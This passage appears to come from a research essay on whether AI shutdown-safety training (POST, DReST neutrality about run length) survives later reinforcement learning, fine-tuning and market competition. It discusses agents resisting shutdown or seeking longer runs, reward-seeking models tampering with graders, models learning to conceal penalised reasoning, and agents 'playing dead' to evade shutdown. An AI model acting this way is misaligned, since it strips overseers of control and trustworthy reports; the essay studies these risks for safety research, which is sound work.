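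| Always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A | No | 0 |
| Tosses a coin every time | Yes, with all three tied | 0.5 |

Error-incoherence depends on which answer the experimenter counts as correct, whereas the axioms concern only whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. The agent with cyclic preferences breaks an axiom, but its errors are perfectly coherent because it makes the same mistake every time, while the coin-tosser has incoherent errors and breaks no axiom.

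The study is still relevant to safety training because an agent with the right preferences can fail to act on them. If long tasks make mistakes less predictable, a neutral agent might sometimes resist shutdown by accident, even without preferring a longer life.

### What this means for a trained violation

None of these studies tested a model trained to break an axiom. Most compare different models at one point in time, so they can't show that a model would lose the effects of such training as it became more capable. Their strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, are also older than those in the ShutdownMod tests.

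Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped. Larger models were more opposed to these futures when the original preference was strong. This might suggest that they would resist having their preferences retrained, but the researchers note that it doesn't show present models actively resisting. Preferences measured this way may also have little effect on behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) made outcomes that models had ranked high or low the consequence of doing a task well. Wang and colleagues report that this had no reliable effect on how well the models performed.

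POST needs an agent that ranks lives of the same length consistently, and a more capable model may do this better, so growing transitivity isn't a problem in itself. Growing decisiveness would be a problem if it extended to choices between lives of different lengths. The decline in cycles would be a bigger problem for a plan that relies on cyclic preferences to make an agent safe.

The usual tests could also mistake successful POST training for failure. Suppose an agent always prefers a good short life to a bad one, but chooses at random, with equal odds, between a long life and either short one. A quarter of the time, it will pick the bad short life over the long one and the long one over the good short one. Because it also picks the good short life over the bad one, its choices will look like a cycle. An agent that chose everything at random would produce cycles at the same rate. If the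 rate later fell, the agent might have started to prefer one length to the other. To find out, testers would have to examine choices between lives of different lengths separately.

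## What pressures during and after training would remove a trained-in violation?

An agent that once chose evenly between long and short lives could come to prefer one without deciding to close the gap in its preferences. Developers often continue training a model after adding a safety measure and keep the versions that score well, and customers then choose among the resulting products. Each step favours some behaviours over others and could remove a violation without anyone intending it.

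### What later rewards do to random choice

Researchers often model a training task as a Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows its state and gets a reward that depends on that state and its action. Every such process has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. As Thornley explains, training for POST therefore has to hide something from the agent, and DReST hides the agent's earlier runs. If a later stage of training drops DReST, the agent loses its incentive to choose at random.

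An even split can still be optimal if both lengths of life earn exactly the same reward. But exact ties are rare, and GRPO, a common training algorithm, can turn a tiny difference in reward into a strong training signal. GRPO has a model attempt the same task several times, then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts are long lives that earn 1.001 and half are short lives that earn 1. The average is 1.0005 and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so the long lives score +1 and the short ones −1. The scores would be the same if the long lives had earned 2. Length has less effect when rewards also vary for other reasons.

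The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation inspired by population genetics to predict how reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour. In the simplest equation of this kind, the share p of attempts that show some behaviour changes at a rate proportional to g × p(1 − p), where g is the behaviour's advantage in reward, measured in standard deviations. Since p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, the same advantage shifts an even split about 25 times as fast as a 99–1 split. Later training can therefore disturb the even split that DReST aims for more easily than any other split.

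Language models lose randomness during reinforcement learning. The usual measure is policy entropy, which *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines as the entropy of the model's choice of next token (a word or part of a word), averaged over its responses. NEUTRALITY applies the same kind of formula to the choice of length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. Training reinforces whatever has already succeeded, so the model tries fewer alternatives and has fewer chances to discover others that work. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports that the entropy of its research agents dropped sharply while their rewards were still below what they could eventually achieve. The agents kept using their tools but ran nearly identical searches.

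These measurements don't directly show what would happen to a choice between lengths. If a model chooses its length with a single token in a response of 1,000, a fair coin toss adds only about 0.0007 to the average entropy per token. The average could therefore fall a lot while the model still chose its length at random, or hardly change if it stopped doing so. Better evidence comes from the first gridworld study, where the default agents learned to choose the long life almost every time when it earned more.

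Developers have their own reasons to prevent entropy loss. According to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the loss often makes a model more likely to solve a problem on one attempt, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. One remedy is to add a bonus for entropy to the reward. Suppose the long life earns Δ more than the short one, and the bonus is β times the entropy of the choice between them. The best policy then satisfies

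log(p / (1 − p)) = Δ/β,

where p is the probability of the long life. If Δ = β, the agent chooses the long life 73% of the time, and if Δ = 3β, it does so 95% of the time. A bonus keeps some randomness but doesn't restore an even split. A bonus on every token is even less precise, because the model can earn it by varying its wording.

Keeping DReST in every later stage of training would be more reliable. Developers could also measure the model's NEUTRALITY regularly and return to an earlier version when it falls. *Long-MDR* uses a similar procedure for ordinary entropy. When entropy keeps falling but the reward has stopped rising, training restarts from a version saved before the collapse, with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

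### Traits that change along with what is rewarded

Later training can also change dispositions that it neither rewards nor penalises. When the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, they also developed floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the same process in language models with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

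ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

Here s measures how strongly a response shows some trait, T is the average of s over the model's responses, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies a response's probability. The first term is positive if responses with the trait become more likely. The second term accounts for changes in how strongly a given response shows the trait, and is zero for any trait that an observer can determine from the response alone.

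To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were correct 10% or 25% of the time, the model didn't learn to follow them. When they were correct 50% of the time, one of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. At 75% and 90%, two of three runs did. Adding up the covariances predicted the final change in this tendency to within 0.016 on average.

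The equation accounts for changes from one training step to the next and can't forecast a whole training run. But it shows what to ask about neutrality. Let s be 1 if the agent doesn't give anything up to influence its shutdown, and 0 if it does. Qwen3-8B still paid 30% of the time after DReST training. If a training step made each paying response 10% more likely, that share would rise to 33%, and T would fall by 0.03. Whether this happens depends on the tasks:

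- Training would favour neutrality if trying to run longer wastes effort, for instance because the time limit is fixed.
- Training would mostly ignore neutrality if no task lets the agent influence its shutdown.
- Training would remove neutrality if agents that secure more time finish more work and earn more reward.

Much routine training probably falls into the middle case, because the training software decides when a run ends. Soubki and colleagues found that internal features with almost no initial correlation with reward stayed close to their starting levels overall. But developers who want agents for long projects may train them on tasks where asking for more time or restarting a stopped process earns more reward. A general habit of persistence could then spread beyond those tasks and replace neutrality, even if none of them involved a shutdown command.

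Training can't reinforce a response that the model never produces, so an agent that never gives something up to influence shutdown is safer from this process than one that does so 30% of the time. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes related "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's starting point affects what training amplifies. It would therefore help if developers trained the agent to refuse such trades in almost all cases before any heavy reinforcement learning begins.

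Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response shows an unwanted trait. For neutrality, this would mean penalising any sacrifice the agent makes only to change when it is shut down. But penalties can backfire. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning, and the models learned to conceal it. An agent penalised for extending its run may likewise learn to conceal its reason for doing so, although the length of the run would be harder to hide.

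### Why varied training could favour persistence

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A reward-seeking model reasons about what its grader will reward and acts accordingly, instead of learning a separate way to do each task.

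*Physics of RL* explains the mechanism with a toy model. In each environment, an agent can either use a local skill or think about how to get reward. Each approach improves with use, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. With only one environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts out sufficiently more effective or improves fast enough to catch up. With more environments, improvements in each one carry over to the others, which favors the approach whose improvements carry over best. Reward-seeking can therefore win even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. The paper acknowledges that some of the model's assumptions are unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a local skill doesn't help an agent that is seeking reward.

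An agent could be neutral about shutdown in any environment, so varied training could spread neutrality too, but only if it earns reward in many environments. Ordinary tasks give an agent no extra reward for being equally willing to have a long or a short life, while continuing until the work is done is useful in almost all of them. Varied training without DReST would therefore probably favour persistence. Using DReST across a wide range of tasks would instead favour a general habit of neutrality. The better performance of DReST agents on unfamiliar grids suggests that this is feasible, though those grids were all variations on one simple task.

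A reward-seeking agent would be a serious problem even if developers did this. It would choose trajectory lengths at random while DReST rewarded it for doing so, and might stop once it concluded that nobody was grading it. Tests that looked like training wouldn't reveal whether it would stop, so developers would need to test agents in situations where the agents had good reason to think randomising would earn them nothing.

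The evidence that reinforcement learning produces such agents is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and the later versions sided with the grader more often. vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* but didn't find the effect. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation from the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were assigned separate cybersecurity tasks. Independent investigators found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. Brennan and colleagues note that this doesn't show how the agents came to behave that way.

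### How long does safety training last?

Developers may also fine-tune a finished model for a new purpose, such as writing code for one company. Brennan and colleagues model how this later training affects an agent that has learned to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The agent counts how often each choice has earned a reward, and makes each choice with a probability proportional to its count.

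Suppose the agent has seen 100 cases, and following the rule earned the reward in 90 of them. It then breaks the rule 10% of the time. If later training rewards only task completion, 13 more cases double the rate of violations to about 20%, but it takes 80 before the agent breaks the rule as often as it follows it. A rare but serious violation can therefore become much more common long before the agent's usual behaviour changes. If the agent had first seen 1,000 cases in the same proportions, it would need 800 more to break the rule as often as it follows it.

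The protection is weaker if the agent forgets older cases. An agent that remembers only the last 100 cases would break the rule half the time after about 45 cases of task-only training, however many cases it had seen before. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks and found signs that memory matters for them too. They don't claim that large language models learn the same way. If they do, mixing DReST tasks into later training would help, because each task would add a recent case that favors following the rule.

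A rule that developers build in permanently would avoid this problem, but Brennan and colleagues point out that the agent then couldn't learn that the rule was mistaken. Later training could weaken an absolute prohibition, like the ones Barrington proposes, if the network had learned it. The prohibition would be permanent only if it were outside the trained network, for example in a separate program that blocks forbidden actions.

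Some desirable dispositions have proved fairly robust. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained OpenAI models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, risk awareness and corrigibility. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside their training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This supports Thorstad's optimism about ordinary training. It is less encouraging for POST, because truthfulness and corrigibility fit naturally with being a good assistant and are useful in many tasks. Choosing between lengths at random has neither advantage, so a model may lose it more easily.

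The order of training also matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Their results suggest that salient features of the tasks were an important influence on the agents' behavior. A finished program or a collected coin is probably more salient to an agent than the length of its run. If so, later training on tasks like programming or coin collecting could teach the agent to care about finishing and leave it with little of its neutrality.

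A mathematical guarantee would be more reassuring than these experiments. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will still do so in a similar one. Suppose that every policy whose expected reward is within 0.1 of the best possible shuts down in fewer than 50 steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within 0.05 of the best shuts down in fewer than 51, unless the agent "plays dead" by moving to a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that it can leave. Even a tiny change to the environment can create such a state.

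This result still holds after some retraining, because it covers every policy close enough to the best one. But it applies only where every good policy involves shutting down soon, whereas POST is meant for agents that might do better by staying on. Gunter and colleagues also prove a result for language models that limits how fast the probability of shutdown can fall as inputs move away from those that developers tested. That result assumes the model stays fixed, so it does not cover fine-tuning.

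An even split between short and long lives should at least deteriorate gradually. If a small update raises the log-odds of choosing the long life from 0 to 0.1, the probability rises only from 50% to 52.5%. But 100 such updates in the same direction would raise it to 99.995%. Developers who checked between updates would have time to notice the change, while a single test before release could miss later changes.

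### Competitors and exploiters

Competition can remove a violation even if each model keeps it, because developers may stop using the training method. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models training recipes as a population in which developers are more likely to copy the recipes that do well. If two recipes start out equally common and the one with DReST spreads 2% less in each generation of models, its share falls to 47% after five generations and 27% after fifty. Each generation takes months to build, so copying alone would remove DReST slowly. But a developer that thinks neutrality is losing it customers can drop DReST at once. The strength of this pressure depends on the size of the safety tax, which nobody has measured for realistic work.

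Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* gives reasons to expect slower change. Companies write documents describing how their models should behave, and rewriting them means getting many teams to agree again. Companies may also have adapted their training pipelines to the existing design, tested it with vast numbers of users, and grown proud of it. This inertia would protect POST once a company had adopted it, but it also makes POST harder to adopt. A rule requiring every leading developer to use such a safeguard would remove the competitive disadvantage of using it.

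Other agents could also exploit a violation, for instance with a money pump against cyclic preferences or a decoy against an agent that breaks regularity. If an agent loses money this way, its owner may retrain it on records of the failed deals, which would bring back the pressure from reward optimisation.

A neutral agent is more exposed to forged shutdown commands from a hostile agent, but a rival couldn't get a better price by threatening to have it shut down. A neutral agent wouldn't make a concession just to lower the odds of an early shutdown, whereas an agent that wants to keep running might. Developers could have a separate system check for forged commands, so the agent itself wouldn't need to care about them.

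### When natural selection favours inconsistency

Natural selection can favour inconsistent choices. In *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007), Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed that an animal maximising its fitness can violate transitivity. McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston extended the argument in *Natural selection can favour "irrational" behaviour* (2014), showing that an animal maximising its rate of food intake can violate both transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the food it sees now may indicate what will be available soon.

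A simple example shows how this works. A bird can eat a seed (4 units of energy in one minute), a berry (6 units in two minutes) or a nut (8 units in three minutes). Berries grow only in rich areas, where the bird could otherwise gather 2.5 units a minute. In poor areas, it could gather only 1. Subtracting what it could have gathered in the same time gives the net value of each choice:

| Available foods | Likely area | Seed | Berry | Nut | Best choice |
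|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and berry | Rich | 1.5 | 1 | – | Seed |
| Berry and nut | Rich | – | 1 | 0.5 | Berry |
| Seed and nut | Poor | 3 | – | 5 | Nut |
| All three | Rich | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Seed |

The bird chooses seeds over berries, berries over nuts, and nuts over seeds. It also switches from nuts to seeds when berries are added to a choice between seeds and nuts, which violates menu-independence and regularity. As with Sen's guest, who learns something from the offer of cocaine, the bird's choices become consistent if we count "a nut in a rich area" and "a nut in a poor area" as different options.

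Animal experiments partly support this kind of explanation. Melissa Bateson and colleagues found that adding a third artificial flower changed wild hummingbirds' preferences between the first two. But Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik showed in 2004 that similar effects in starlings appeared or disappeared depending on whether the birds were in the same energetic state in each condition, so some of the apparent inconsistency was a sensible response to hunger.

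Selection can also favour random choice. In another example from Brennan and colleagues, the environment rewards agents for completing a task in 80% of generations and for following a rule in the other 20%. In each generation, all copies of an agent face the same conditions, and only those that make the rewarded choice reproduce. An agent that always completes the task succeeds 80% of the time, but its lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. The lineage grows fastest if each copy chooses at random, with an 80% chance of completing the task and a 20% chance of following the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

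Ordinary reinforcement learning lacks the shared risk that would favor a model that mixes its choices. It averages rewards over many attempts, so one bad batch doesn't erase everything the model has learned, and always completing the task earns the most reward. Shared risk is more plausible after release, when one scandal could lead a company to withdraw every copy of a model. Even then, the company could retrain the model instead of replacing it with a competitor that mixed its choices.

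The bird's situation applies more easily to AI agents. The tools available to an agent may indicate what kind of task it faces, and an agent that has almost used up its computing budget may reasonably choose differently from one that has just started. Training could preserve such seemingly inconsistent choices because they earn more reward, but a designer can't count on those same inconsistencies to make shutdown safe. DReST addresses this by rewarding random choice, much as shared risk favors random choice in a lineage of copies.

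The table below summarizes these pressures. "Measured" means researchers have observed the pressure or a closely related effect in an experiment. The other pressures are inferred.

| Axiom and violation | Reward optimisation | Varied training | Later fine-tuning | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness: random choice between lengths | Measured: token entropy falls, and default gridworld agents settle on one length. Inferred: trained randomness fades without DReST | Inferred: fades unless many tasks reward it | Inferred: drifts gradually towards one length | Inferred: developers may drop it, but exploiters gain little if the agent remembers past offers |
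| Independence: neutrality about the odds of shutdown | Inferred: fades where extra time earns more reward | Inferred: general persistence replaces it | Inferred: sacrifices for extra time become more common before the usual behaviour changes | Inferred: customers may prefer persistent agents, but threats of shutdown lose their force |
| Continuity: absolute priority for obedience | Inferred: weakens if disobedience occurs and earns more | Inferred: survives if many tasks reward obedience | Measured: broad training in corrigibility and other good traits resists adversarial pressure. Inferred: absolute priority is harder to keep | Inferred: developers may relax it if it makes agents too cautious |
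| Transitivity: cyclic preferences | Measured: more capable models usually show fewer cycles. Inferred: reward optimisation contributes to this | Inferred: fades unless the cycle helps in many tasks | Inferred: fades if consistent choices earn more | Inferred: money pumps punish it |
| Menu-independence: rankings that change with the menu | Inferred: survives where the menu carries useful information | Inferred: spreads only if the same cues are useful across tasks | Inferred: changes when the cues change meaning | Inferred: others exploit it by adding options |
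| Regularity: added options that make an existing one likelier | Inferred: survives only where the effect earns reward | Inferred: spreads only if it helps in many tasks | Inferred: changes with the new tasks | Inferred: others exploit it with decoys |
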